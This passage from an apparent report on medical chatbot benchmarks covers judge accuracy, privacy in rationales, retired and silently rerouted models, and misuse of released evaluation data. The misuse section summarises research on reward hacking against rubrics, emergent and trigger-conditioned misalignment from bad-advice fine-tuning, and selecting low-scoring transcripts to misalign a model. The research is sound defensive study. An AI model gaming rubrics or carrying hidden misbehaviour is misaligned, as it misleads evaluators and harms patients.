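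### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

Developers can deal with some of this uncertainty by publishing human labels for a sample of conversations beside the judge's verdicts. Readers can then estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of acceptable conversations it passes) and specificity (the share of unacceptable ones it fails). To calculate these rates for MedPI, a developer might count scores of 3 and 4 as passes.

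The passes a judge reports are a mixture of acceptable conversations and unacceptable ones that it let through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction, which health researchers also use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 70% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 0.9. If its specificity is 0.8, the corrected rate is

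(0.7 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 71%

At a specificity of 0.6, the true pass rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. The judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the first case, but in the second they make the pass rate look 10 points too high. A reader who has only the 70% can't tell these cases apart. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge does no better than chance and the formula divides by zero, so the true rate can't be recovered.

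A judge can also distort a comparison between models. If it passes 70% of each of two models' conversations but is more lenient with one model, the true pass rates could be 71% and 60%. The human-labeled sample therefore has to cover every model, with enough labels to estimate the judge's errors for each.

A random sample of 100 conversations with a true pass rate of 71% contains only 29 failures, and the estimate of specificity depends entirely on them. If that estimate is 0.8, its 95% margin of error is about ±0.15. Even if sensitivity were known exactly, the corrected pass rate could be between about 64% and 76%.

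Developers can include more conversations that the judge failed, but they should publish how they chose the sample so that readers can weight it correctly. They can also plant errors. Shawon and colleagues replaced some facts with similar but wrong ones, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension", because their simulated patients described medical facts so accurately that a grader could have looked good by approving everything. The judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 across all 1,786 facts, but only 0.24 on the 292 altered ones.

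Agreement between the two human annotators was little better, at 0.73 overall and 0.30 on the altered facts. Subtle medical errors are hard for people to identify too, so a sample with one label per conversation could make a judge look worse or better than it is. It's more informative to have several clinicians label each conversation and to publish every label with a random code for each clinician. These labels require the same care as PatientSim's expert ratings.

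### Private details, expected answers and false claims

Developers who remove identifying details from a transcript can easily forget to remove them from the rationales. If MedPI replaced Eleanor Rutherford's name with a placeholder in the transcript, her name could still appear in any of the 15 discussions of her conversation. A rationale can also put details that the patient mentioned many messages apart, such as a job, a rare symptom and a relative's habits, into one paragraph. If the patient's profile was based on a hospital record, that paragraph could make a real person identifiable again. How often judges repeat such details is unknown.

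The developer can keep names and contact details out of rationales by removing them before the judge sees the transcript, since a judge rarely needs them to assess medical advice. If the judge has already scored the unredacted transcripts, the developer should keep a list of everything removed from each one and search the matching rationales for those details. An exact search won't catch a paraphrase, so someone also needs to read a sample of the rationales.

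A judge with access to the source record could include private facts in its rationale that never came up in the conversation. Vu and colleagues generated their conversations from real patients' questionnaires but did not give them to the judges, which ran on outside companies' servers. If a judge needs the record to check a diagnosis, access to its rationales should be at least as restricted as access to the record.

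Rationales can also reveal the contents of a private rubric. If a judge criticizes a doctor for not asking about a recent head injury, readers learn that the rubric rewards that question. With a few dozen rationales for the same case, a reader could reconstruct much of the rubric, and a developer could train a model to satisfy it. Software can search for wording that overlaps with the criteria or the reference answer, but a useful rationale will nearly always hint at what the judge was looking for. If the rubric for a case is private, the rationales for that case should stay private too.

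The third danger is that readers will mistake a judge's medical error for expert opinion. MedPI's format makes this more likely because it imitates a discussion among a panel of experts. Suppose the simulated panel praised a doctor for recommending valproate, an epilepsy drug that can cause birth defects, to a patient trying to conceive. Someone who read the praise on its own might believe that specialists had approved the advice.

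Each rationale should carry its own label, such as "Written by Gemini 2.5; not reviewed by a clinician", because a warning in the dataset's description won't help once someone has copied the rationale elsewhere. The label should include the exact model version, since the company may later retire it. Developers should also remove any titles or credentials that the model has invented for its panelists. Clinicians can then review a sample, starting with claims about doses, drug interactions and when to seek emergency care. When they find a mistake, they should leave the text in place and add a correction beside it, because a reader studying the judge needs to see its original output.

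## Repeating an evaluation after its models are retired

A commercial model runs on its company's servers, so nobody else can use it once the company switches it off. According to its deprecation schedule, OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3, two of the nine models that played the doctor in MedPI, on December 11, 2026, about 11 months after Lumos published the benchmark. On January 14, 2027, it will shut down GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, and two versions of GPT-4o, the model behind one of the chatbots in the Oxford trial.

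OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, and warns that previews may get as little as two weeks. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, but its notice for GPT-4.1 is dated October 14, only three months before the shutdown. A journal can take more than three months to review a paper. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this is unlikely to help an outsider who wants to check one result.

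Prompts can disappear too. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation tools and for reusable prompts, which developers had stored on its servers. A team that kept its judge prompt only on those servers could lose it before the model is retired.

### What happened to MedPI's judges

MedPI's judges came from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, whose retirement date kept changing. In May 2026, Google Cloud listed it as no earlier than October 16. On August 3, Google removed the shutdown dates from the pages for the Gemini API, which developers use to access the models, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation. On September 18, Google limited the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, but said it would keep serving the models "until further notice".

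Google gave notice 45 days later, in its November 2 release notes (reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*), that it would automatically redirect requests for two of the models to newer ones from December 1. It confirmed the change in its December 1 notes.

| Model named in the request | Model that answers since December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
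| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |

Fajardo and colleagues name only the model family, so a reader can't tell which row applies to MedPI's judges. The judges' discussions and scores may even have come from different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro also played one of the doctors, and it is no longer available through the Gemini API either.

The table may not apply to Google Cloud, which offers the same models separately. A user noted in a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, that Google Cloud listed a retirement date of October 20, 2026 for a model that had no shutdown date on the Gemini API. A paper therefore needs to name both the model and the service used to access it.

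Independent researchers can lose access to a model before the original team does. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, c-endo reported that a new project got an error from Gemini 2.5 Pro while Google's documentation still listed the model as available. During that period, a team that had already used the model could repeat an evaluation that an independent researcher with a new account could not.

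### Why a silent substitute is worse than an error

If another model answers under a retired model's name, a researcher repeating an evaluation gets a full set of scores and may publish them as the work of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) calls a silent reroute "a worse deal than a shutdown" for people who build apps. It is worse for evaluations too, because after a shutdown the researcher would get an error message and know that the experiment can't run.

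Suppose a researcher rescored MedPI's transcripts with Gemini 2.5 Pro from late November into December, taking the AI doctors in alphabetical order. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have judged the two Claude models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would have judged Llama and o3. If the newer judge gives scores five points higher on average, Llama and o3 would gain five points relative to the Claude models solely because the judge changed.

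The newer models no longer accept sampling settings such as temperature, and Firerun reports that some old settings now cause errors. An error may therefore alert researchers who fixed the temperature to the change, but those who relied on the defaults may not notice it.

A provider can substitute a different model even when the model's name includes a date. In May 2025, Google redirected requests for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to a version released on May 6. Since October 8, 2026, Google has also sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash was one of the four judges in Kiuchi and colleagues' counseling study, so anyone who repeats that study through the Gemini API under the same model name will be testing a different judge.

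Researchers can watch for model changes by saving the model version that the service returns with each response, if it returns one. They can also keep a few dozen transcripts with known scores and have the judge score them again at the start and end of every session. A sudden shift in those scores would be a good reason to stop and check whether the model had changed, though it wouldn't prove that it had.

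### What outsiders can still do with MedPI

The retirements don't affect reanalysis, and a new judge can still rescore the transcripts. But outsiders can't repeat the original judging, because they don't have the judge prompts or know exactly which model was used, and that model may no longer be available.

The evaluation cannot be rerun exactly. Three of the nine models that played the doctor (Llama 3.3, GPT OSS 120b and MedGemma) are open-weight, so anyone could download and run them long after OpenAI has shut down GPT-5. But Lumos's release includes neither the patient records nor the simulator needed to recreate the patients.

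The old transcripts can't replace the patients when someone tests a new model on the same cases, because the new model, as the doctor, will ask different questions. If it asks Eleanor Rutherford whether she has ever been pregnant and no earlier doctor did, the files contain no answer.

The first of two partial substitutes is to cut a transcript after one of the patient's messages and have the new model write the next reply, which turns MedPI into a test like HealthBench. A judge could then compare that reply with the original doctor's. This would show how the new model handles Eleanor's description of her seizures, but not whether it would have obtained that description.

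The other option is to rebuild each patient from what they said. A researcher could use the patient identifier to collect every symptom, drug and family detail the patient mentioned into one record, then give it to a new simulator. The record would leave out anything that no doctor asked about and the patient didn't mention. It could also contain contradictions, since the model playing the patient may have improvised different answers in different conversations. Scores from these rebuilt patients wouldn't be comparable with those in the MedPI paper.

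### What a rerun needs

Rerunning MedPI involves many more models than the nine that play the doctor. Models also play the patient, estimate the patient's emotions and represent the meaning of each memory as numbers, and a change to any of these three can alter the conversation. Others label whether the conversation reached a reasonable conclusion, write the judges' discussion and assign the scores.

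| What a rerun needs | Why | What Fajardo and colleagues provide |
|---|---|---|
| A snapshot (a fixed, dated version) of every model | Models with similar names can behave differently | Doctors' names without dates; the judges' family; no name for the model that plays the patient |
| Prompts for the doctor, patient and judge | Different instructions can change the conversation or the score | The doctor's prompt and one of the patient's |
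| Sampling settings | They affect how much replies vary, and defaults can change | "Standard configuration", without values |
| Retry and exclusion rules | They determine which conversations end up in the results | A target of up to three runs per patient; no rule for failures |
| Code | It controls what the patient remembers and when the conversation ends | A description |
| The full rubric | The judge has to know what separates a 2 from a 3 | Mostly one-sentence descriptions |
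| Raw judge output | It shows whether software misread the judge's reply | Rationales and final scores |
| The date of every call | It helps establish which version answered | None |

A description of MedPI's simulated patient can't replace the code, because it leaves out details of how the patient's memory works. The simulator chooses memories by comparing their meaning, age, importance and emotional tone with the current moment. The paper names a formula for each comparison but doesn't give the weight of each one or the rate at which old memories fade. Two programmers could follow the description faithfully and still build patients that recall different things. One patient might mention a drug allergy when the doctor asks about medication while the other doesn't, which could change the doctor's safety score.

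The embedding model, which turns memories into numbers, can also be retired. Google shut down its text-embedding-004 model in January 2026. MedPI's paper doesn't identify the embedding model it used. A replacement could change which memories count as relevant, and therefore what the patient says, even if the model playing the patient stayed the same.

Retry rules matter because failures may not be random, as with MedPI's missing conversations. If ten of 100 conversations crash, a team that retries them until they finish will report on all 100, while a team that drops them will report on 90 that may be easier on average. Both teams could describe their method as "one conversation per patient".

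Since no rerun will match the original conversations exactly, the developer should say in advance what would count as success, such as the same ranking of the top three models or averages within a stated margin. Repeated runs from the original evaluation are the best basis for that margin, because they show how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

### What medical reporting guidelines require

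Several guidelines for medical research already call for parts of this list. CHART, which covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, calls for researchers to identify the model and its version, provide their prompts, state when and how they queried the chatbot, and share its responses. TRIPOD-LLM, which covers a wider range of medical research with language models, calls for the model version and details of how the model generated its text, including settings such as temperature. MI-CLEAR-LLM, a shorter checklist for studies of accuracy, calls for the exact wording of the prompts, the dates of the queries, and how the researchers handled randomness in the model's answers.

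A benchmark like MedPI also depends on its judges and the model playing the patient, so each needs the same documentation as the chatbot under test, in a separate entry.

After December 11, readers won't be able to run gpt-5-2025-08-07 through OpenAI's standard service, even if a paper correctly identifies it as the model that played the doctor. Knowing the exact version will still help them choose a replacement and interpret any difference in results. When a model is about to be retired, the most valuable of CHART's requests is probably the one for the model's responses, because saved responses can still be rescored years later.

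### Judges that outlast their companies' schedules

The most durable remedy is for the evaluation team to run an open-weight judge on its own computers, as the medical benchmark DischargeBench does. No company can withdraw or replace a model file that the team has already saved. The team still has to record exactly which file, software and settings it used, because a compressed version of the same model can give different scores.

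The best open-weight judge may be less accurate than the best commercial one, and its scores can be reproducible but wrong. One solution is to score the same transcripts with both, using the commercial judge for the main results and the open-weight judge as a permanent reference. If the commercial judge is retired, later researchers can still use the open-weight judge's scores to compare new models with old ones.

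DischargeBench also records abstentions, the cases in which the judge declines to decide. These matter when someone replaces the judge. Suppose a judge passes 60 of 100 conversations, fails 20 and abstains on 20. The pass rate is 75% if the developer leaves out the abstentions and 60% if they count as failures. A new judge that never abstains could pass anywhere from 60 to 80 of the conversations while agreeing with the old judge on every case the old one decided. Without a record of the abstentions, the change in pass rate would look like disagreement between the judges.

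ClinConsensus uses more than one judge, which gives some protection if one of them is retired, but the developer has to publish each judge's scores separately. Suppose three judges give a model 60, 66 and 72, for an average of 66. If the most lenient judge is no longer available, the average falls to 63 although the model hasn't changed. With separate scores, a reader can recalculate the old average using only the two remaining judges. If the judges all run on companies' servers, they could all be retired within a few years.

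PatientAgentBench prints its judge prompts verbatim, which takes almost no effort. If MedPI had done the same, a new judge could at least have followed the original instructions. Its scores might still differ, because developers usually adjust a prompt until it works well with a particular model, and another model may apply the same words more strictly.

### Bridging the old judge and the new one

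None of these measures shows how a replacement judge's scores relate to the old ones. To find out, a developer can run a bridge study, in which both judges score the same transcripts. Because the transcripts are identical, any difference in the scores comes from the judges or from random variation between runs. The developer can estimate the random variation by having each judge score the transcripts twice.

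In a hypothetical example, two judges score 100 conversations from each of three models on a scale from 0 to 100. Each of a model's conversations is with a different patient.

| Model | Old judge | New judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 68 | +6 |
| B | 58 | 64 | +6 |
| C | 60 | 57 | −3 |

The average change is (6 + 6 − 3) ÷ 3 = +3, so a developer might subtract three points from every score the new judge gives. The corrected scores are 65 for A, 61 for B and 54 for C. The old judge scored C two points above B, but the corrected scores put C seven points below B. Subtracting the same number from every score can't restore the old order because it leaves the gaps between the models unchanged.

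The developer should check that the difference between the models' changes isn't noise. Suppose the difference between the two judges' scores for a conversation has a standard deviation of 12 points. With 100 conversations per model, the standard error of each model's change is 12 ÷ √100 = 1.2 points. The changes for A and C are nine points apart, and the standard error of that gap is √(1.2² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.7, which gives a 95% margin of about ±3.3 points. The gap is well outside that margin, so changing the judge affected C differently from A. With only ten conversations per model, the margin would be about ±10.5 points, and the developer couldn't tell whether the gap was noise.

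The change may differ between models for several reasons. A judge may favor answers from its own company's models, or prefer a longer or warmer style that only some doctors have. On MedPI's scale, a conversation that already has a 4 can't gain from a more lenient judge, so strong models may gain less than weak ones. A new judge may also be stricter about drug safety and more lenient about empathy, in which case the developer needs to compare the judges on each dimension as well as on the total.

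A separate correction for each model works for A, B and C, but not for a model added after the old judge was retired. If the new judge scores model D at 66, its score on the old judge's scale could be 60 if the change of judge affects D as it did A and B, 63 if it has the average effect, or 69 if it affects D as it did C. Model A scored 62 on the old scale, so D could be better or worse than A.

If the old transcripts are public, the developer can avoid this problem by having the new judge score all of them and comparing every model on the new scale, where A has 68 and D has 66. This is usually better than converting scores, and it is one of the strongest practical reasons to publish transcripts. The bridge is still useful because it shows which conclusions depend on the judge. A ranks first under both judges, so that result is fairly secure, but the order of B and C depends on which judge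 is used. The scores can't settle which order is right, so the developer would need clinicians to review a sample.

Outsiders can still make a partial comparison between MedPI's old judges and a new one, because Lumos published the old judges' scores with the transcripts. They can have the new judge score the same conversations and calculate how the scores change. But without the original prompts, a change could come from the new model or from the new instructions. If Gemini 2.5 Pro or Flash did the judging, outsiders can no longer use the Gemini API to measure how much that model's scores vary from run to run.

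HealthBench is in a better position until January 14, because GPT-4.1 and a possible successor can both check the same replies against the same criteria, with GPT-4.1 doing so at least twice. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, but that is general advice to developers and doesn't show that the two models grade medical answers alike. OpenAI also advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching.

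Researchers can also compare both graders with the physician judgments in HealthBench's public files to see whether the new one is more accurate or only different. They can test a new grader this way at any time, but after January 14 they may have to rely on whatever GPT-4.1 output someone has saved.

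## How released evaluation data can be misused

Published transcripts can outlast the models that generated them, and their publisher can't take them back once others have copied them. Anyone can separate a public file from its documentation and use it for something its publisher never intended. Apart from re-identification, four kinds of misuse matter most for medical evaluations.

| What someone takes | What they do with it | Who could be harmed | Evidence |
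|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and model answers | Train a model on them, often by accident | Hospitals and patients who rely on an inflated score | Good evidence that it happens; the effect on scores is uncertain but may be a few points |
| Rubrics | Train a model to satisfy them | The same people | Researchers do this openly; part of the gain seems real |
| Harmful advice | Fine-tune a model on it | The model's users | Strong for deliberately bad advice; untested for benchmark transcripts |
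| Any generated advice | Present it as medical guidance | Readers who follow it | A plausible concern that nobody has measured |

### How test material reaches training data

OpenAI put HealthBench's prompts on GitHub, and it no longer controls every copy. Someone else has posted a dataset on Hugging Face that pairs HealthBench prompts with answers from GPT-5. Its two columns contain the conversation so far and the answer, with no rubric, score or notice that the text comes from a test. If OpenAI corrected or withdrew HealthBench, this copy would stay as it is.

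Pairs of prompts and answers are also a standard format for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A developer collecting medical conversations could include this dataset without realizing that it comes from an evaluation. Fine-tuning would then train the model on GPT-5's answers to HealthBench questions, and the model's HealthBench score would probably rise if those answers were good.

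Test material can also enter training data when developers collect text from the web. They usually keep only the documents that a quality filter ranks highest, and some filters rank benchmark questions very highly. If a filter keeps the top 5% of documents and a leaked question is among them, the question's share of the data becomes 20 times as large (1 ÷ 0.05). *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, estimates an effect of about this size for a filter that OLMo 2's developers used. The Gaperon team's own filter didn't noticeably favor benchmark text, so developers can reduce this risk by choosing a different filter.

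MedPI's transcripts would contaminate a test differently, because each new model has a new conversation with the patient. But the model playing the doctor starts with the patient's full name. A model trained on the transcripts could associate "Eleanor Rutherford" with a metallic taste before each seizure and ask about it immediately. It would get credit for taking a good history even though it had remembered the symptom from training. Giving the patients new names before each evaluation would remove the most obvious cue.

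### How much contamination raises medical scores

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models only the answer choices from 2,576 medical questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the weakest 9.3%. A detailed case is hard to guess from four possible answers, so the models had probably seen some of these questions before. However, a model can also infer a question from a distinctive set of answers, and a stronger model would be better at this.

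On average, the models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. The gap grew to 14.5 points when the researchers hid the answer choices and asked for a written answer. Even if memorization explained the whole gap, its effect on the total score would be much smaller, because most questions were not reconstructable. For a model that can reconstruct 26.8% of the questions, the average gaps imply an increase of

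- 0.268 × 7.4 ≈ 2.0 points with answer choices
- 0.268 × 14.5 ≈ 3.9 points without them.

These estimates could be too low, since a model may have seen a question that it can't reconstruct.

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes a benchmark built from public question sets. It found contamination ratios of 0.252 for MedGemma-27B and 0.118 for Llama 3.3 70B, much higher than for three other models. Both models were less accurate on a subset of 200 uncontaminated questions. Their reasoning scores barely changed, perhaps because the judge compared their reasoning with new explanations written by medical experts. New grading material may therefore keep old questions useful for longer.

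Another approach is to compare a model's scores on older cases with its scores on cases that appeared after its training data ends. For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities and tested 38 models. Thirty-two scored lower on the newer cases than on the full set, by at most 3.99 points. Yan and colleagues attribute the drops to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge. The newer cases may also have been harder.

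They then gave six models access to medical reference material for cases from January 2026. Qwen3-14B had scored 15.5% on the full set and 8.7% on the January cases, and with the reference material its January score rose to 15.5%. Missing knowledge could therefore explain the whole drop. GPT-5.2 fell from 39.2% to 36.8% and recovered only to 37.2%, so contamination could explain more of its drop. But the reference material might have raised scores on the older cases too, so this comparison can't separate missing knowledge from contamination.

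Contamination can also become a privacy problem. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on medical benchmarks could regenerate 14% to 21% of answer options that the researchers had removed. Models fine-tuned on 10,000 clinical records reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information. If an evaluation transcript contains a real patient's details, a model trained on it could repeat them to someone who has never seen the dataset.

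### Training against a published rubric

Contamination is often accidental, but training a model to satisfy a rubric is deliberate. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. HealthBench provides questions, criteria and point values that could be used for this training.

Researchers openly train models on HealthBench data. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of the 5,000 conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained on the physicians' criteria and point values but reserved HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, for testing. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-32B trained on an easier subset by grading its own answers, then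 outscored OpenAI's o3 on HealthBench Hard.

Researchers can do this honestly if they disclose it and test on different conversations, but readers may mistake the result for a fair comparison of medical ability. The test conversations are new to the model, but their rubrics come from the same group of physicians and reward similar things. A student who has practised on an examiner's old papers has the same advantage. A hospital choosing between Qwen3-32B and o3 could easily give the result too much weight.

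Some of the improvement seems to carry over. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trained models with rubric-based rewards and found gains on CSEDB, a medical benchmark with different data, tasks and criteria. Models can also learn to raise their scores without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found patterns of reward hacking in medical training that recurred in a weaker form on HealthBench. In that analysis, 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria reward the presence of something in the answer, so a model can often gain points by adding material, even if a patient would find the longer answer harder to use.

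Undisclosed training is a bigger problem, because outsiders are unlikely to detect it. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) states that its training data is distinct from HealthBench. Readers can check a statement like this only if the developer publishes the training data.

### Bad medical advice as training data

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and first found it in models trained to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on bad advice has the same effect.

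The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 prompts designed to elicit misbehavior. One copy, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, responded to a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery. The copies trained on correct answers showed no such change, so the cause was the wrong content, not fine-tuning itself. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which matters here because a medical chatbot's mistakes are more likely to be subtle.

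Later experiments confirm the effect for medicine but show its limits. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to prompts outside medicine in 360 of 1,344 attempts (26.8%). Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both very large. When they repeated the experiment with medical data, stopping training early avoided a wider loss of truthfulness in 67% of cases.

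Benchmark transcripts contain both good and bad advice, so experiments with mixed data are the most relevant. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of 6,000 health examples were subtly wrong. *Activation Oracles* (2025) combined bad medical advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat and found negligible misalignment in two small models. The share of bad advice needed to cause misalignment therefore seems to depend on the model and on the rest of the data.

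Mixing harmful training data with harmless data can also hide the resulting misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but when a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. By analogy, a model trained on transcripts whose worst advice was all about seizure drugs might pass a general safety test and still be dangerous for people with epilepsy.

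None of these experiments used benchmark transcripts. Their wrong answers were deliberate, whereas MedPI's doctors were meant to help. Many of MedPI's low scores are for omissions, such as failing to explain the limits of a test, and a model would learn much less harmful behavior from an omission than from advice to avoid doctors. Accidentally training on the full set of transcripts therefore seems unlikely to cause broad misalignment, but nobody has tested this.

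Someone who wanted to train a harmful model could use the scores to select the worst conversations, and might not need many. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used sets of 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers and education. Training on 5% of a set (about 295 examples) misaligned a model roughly as much as training on all of it, while 1% had little effect. The lowest-scoring 5% of MedPI's conversations would be about 355.

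But the scores would save this person very little work. In Paulo and colleagues' test, an off-the-shelf safety classifier separated bad advice from good almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 out of 1. Having a model write the bad advice, as Wang and colleagues did, would be simpler still. Removing the scores from a release would hinder reanalysis much more than this kind of misuse.

A developer who notices that bad training data has misaligned a model can reduce the misalignment with further training. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After they trained it on 120 examples of secure code, it gave almost no misaligned answers. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that models could still misbehave on prompts resembling the original bad data, even after training on 10,000 good examples.

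### Generated advice reused as guidance

The advice in a release can also do harm without being used for further training, if someone presents it to patients as reliable. *Unlikely Storyteller* used OpenAI's o3-mini to answer 1,000 real patients' questions twice, once with a prompt asking for a warmer, more narrative style. The 2,000 replies are available only on request. The paper cites the risk of linking texts to patients, and the concern that someone could repackage the replies as ready-to-use diagnostic guidance or use them to develop prompts that encourage overconfident medical answers.

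The study's results make the concern about repackaging more understandable. The warmer replies connected the patient's emotions to their symptoms 99.1% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the original doctors. But the researchers measured communication, not whether the advice was medically correct, so an open release would have included 1,000 reassuring answers of unknown accuracy. The researchers present repackaging as a possibility and report no case of it.

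The HealthBench copy on Hugging Face shows how easily advice can lose its context. One row gives doses of an antiviral drug for patients on continuous dialysis, which is information for hospital staff. Another recommends formula for a baby with a milk allergy. Neither row indicates who the answer is for or whether a physician has checked it. A third row is about the "Slava virus", apparently an invented outbreak, which GPT-5's answer treats as real. That answer is useful in a test as evidence of how the model handles unconfirmed news, but it would be misinformation if it appeared on a health website.

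Transcripts about suicide, self-harm or drug misuse need more care because the model's mistake may be to give dangerous information, such as a method or an amount. The published transcript would contain that information too, and readers could easily find it by searching for low safety scores. Someone in crisis could also come across it through a search engine, with no one there to respond.

Leaving out every such conversation would hide some of the most serious failures a medical chatbot can make. A developer can instead replace the method, amount or source with a placeholder, in both the transcript and the judge's rationale, and publish the rest. Readers could still see whether the model recognized the danger and urged the person to get help. They couldn't check the claim that was removed, so the developer should have a clinician assess that claim before publication.

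### What the defenses stop

A canary string is a unique marker that a publisher places in a file so that developers can filter the file out of their training data. If a model later reproduces the string, it has probably trained on text that contained it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a canary string doesn't stop a developer who wants to train on the test data.

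Even well-known canaries often end up in training data. According to the blog post *reasons to care about canary strings*, GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and several Claude models could reproduce the string from BIG-bench, a large general benchmark. The string has also appeared in blog posts, so this doesn't prove that the models trained on the questions. Google looks for benchmark questions instead of canaries, which should also catch copies that lack the string. Many publishers don't include a canary at all. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that four widely used benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, have none.

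Canary strings are more informative if each file has a different one, because they can then help identify which file a model trained on. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses the same string in its public repository and its private test items. If a model reproduces that string, it probably trained on the public files, so this would be only weak evidence that the private items leaked.

Other ways of detecting contamination after the fact are also unreliable. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that further reinforcement learning made evidence of contamination harder to detect. The taxonomy *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) concludes that detection methods can reveal contamination but can't rule it out.

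Encryption can keep evaluation data from being collected for training by accident. The publisher puts the files in a password-protected archive and gives the password on the download page. A program that collects web text then gets only unreadable data, while a researcher needs a few extra seconds to open the archive. This protection fails as soon as someone posts an unlocked copy, so *Benchmark Contamination* recommends adding a license that forbids redistribution. The license gives the publisher grounds to ask for a copy's removal, though removing the copy doesn't remove the text from a model that has already trained on it.

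Keeping test cases private offers stronger protection but limits what outside researchers can do. The organizers of MedMCQA, a benchmark of Indian medical entrance questions, keep the answers to the official test private and score submissions themselves. Nananukul and Kejriwal used 1,000 questions from its public validation set instead. Keeping a test private can thus lead independent researchers to use the questions that models are most likely to have seen. Private questions aren't completely secure either, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

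*Excess Separability* recommends a compromise, in which the publisher sets aside a random share of the cases at the start. A model that does much better on the public cases than on the private ones has probably trained on the public ones. The comparison needs a lot of cases, though. Suppose Lumos had published 300 of MedPI's patients and kept 66 private, and patients' average scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the gap would be

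20 × √(1/300 + 1/66) ≈ 2.7 points

and the 95% margin about ±5 points. An even split would narrow the margin only to about ±4. Contamination that added two or three points would probably go unnoticed.

Delaying a release protects only models whose training finishes before the data comes out, and it also delays outside checks. If Lumos had waited a year to publish MedPI, OpenAI would have removed GPT-5 and o3 from its standard service before anyone could compare the published transcripts with new answers from the same models.

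Replacing the test regularly avoids that delay, but it is expensive. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClin*, plan to update their benchmark twice a year with new case reports, and 239 physicians worked on the current version. The new cases also come from real patients, so they bring back some of the privacy questions that invented patients avoid. New questions don't stay new for long, either. *Benchmark Contamination* warns that someone can obtain a test the evening it comes out.

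Warnings inside each record are mainly useful to people. They have to be in the text itself, because someone who copies only the prompts and answers will leave out a separate warning column. Anyone rescoring the transcripts has to remove the warnings first so they don't influence the judge.

Warnings in a text may not stop a model trained on it from absorbing the false claims they flag. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* reports an experiment that fine-tuned models on documents containing false claims labeled as false. The models often repeated the claims as true, and still did so at an average rate of 39.9% when the documents included specific corrections. The effect extended to documents that warned against harmful advice. The cause is unclear. A commenter in the forum discussion *negation neglect* suggests that models may see so many things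 labeled "fake news" in their original training that they learn that such labels are unreliable.

A label works better if it is an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, but the developer training the model has to add it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) placed an instruction to act as a malicious assistant before each bad example. The resulting models were much less misaligned when the instruction was absent, presumably because they had learned to associate the bad behavior with it. Dubiński and colleagues found that similar instructions could later trigger the behavior. A publisher can make this technique easier to use by clearly marking which answers are harmful, but developers may still choose not to use it.

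### The case for publishing anyway

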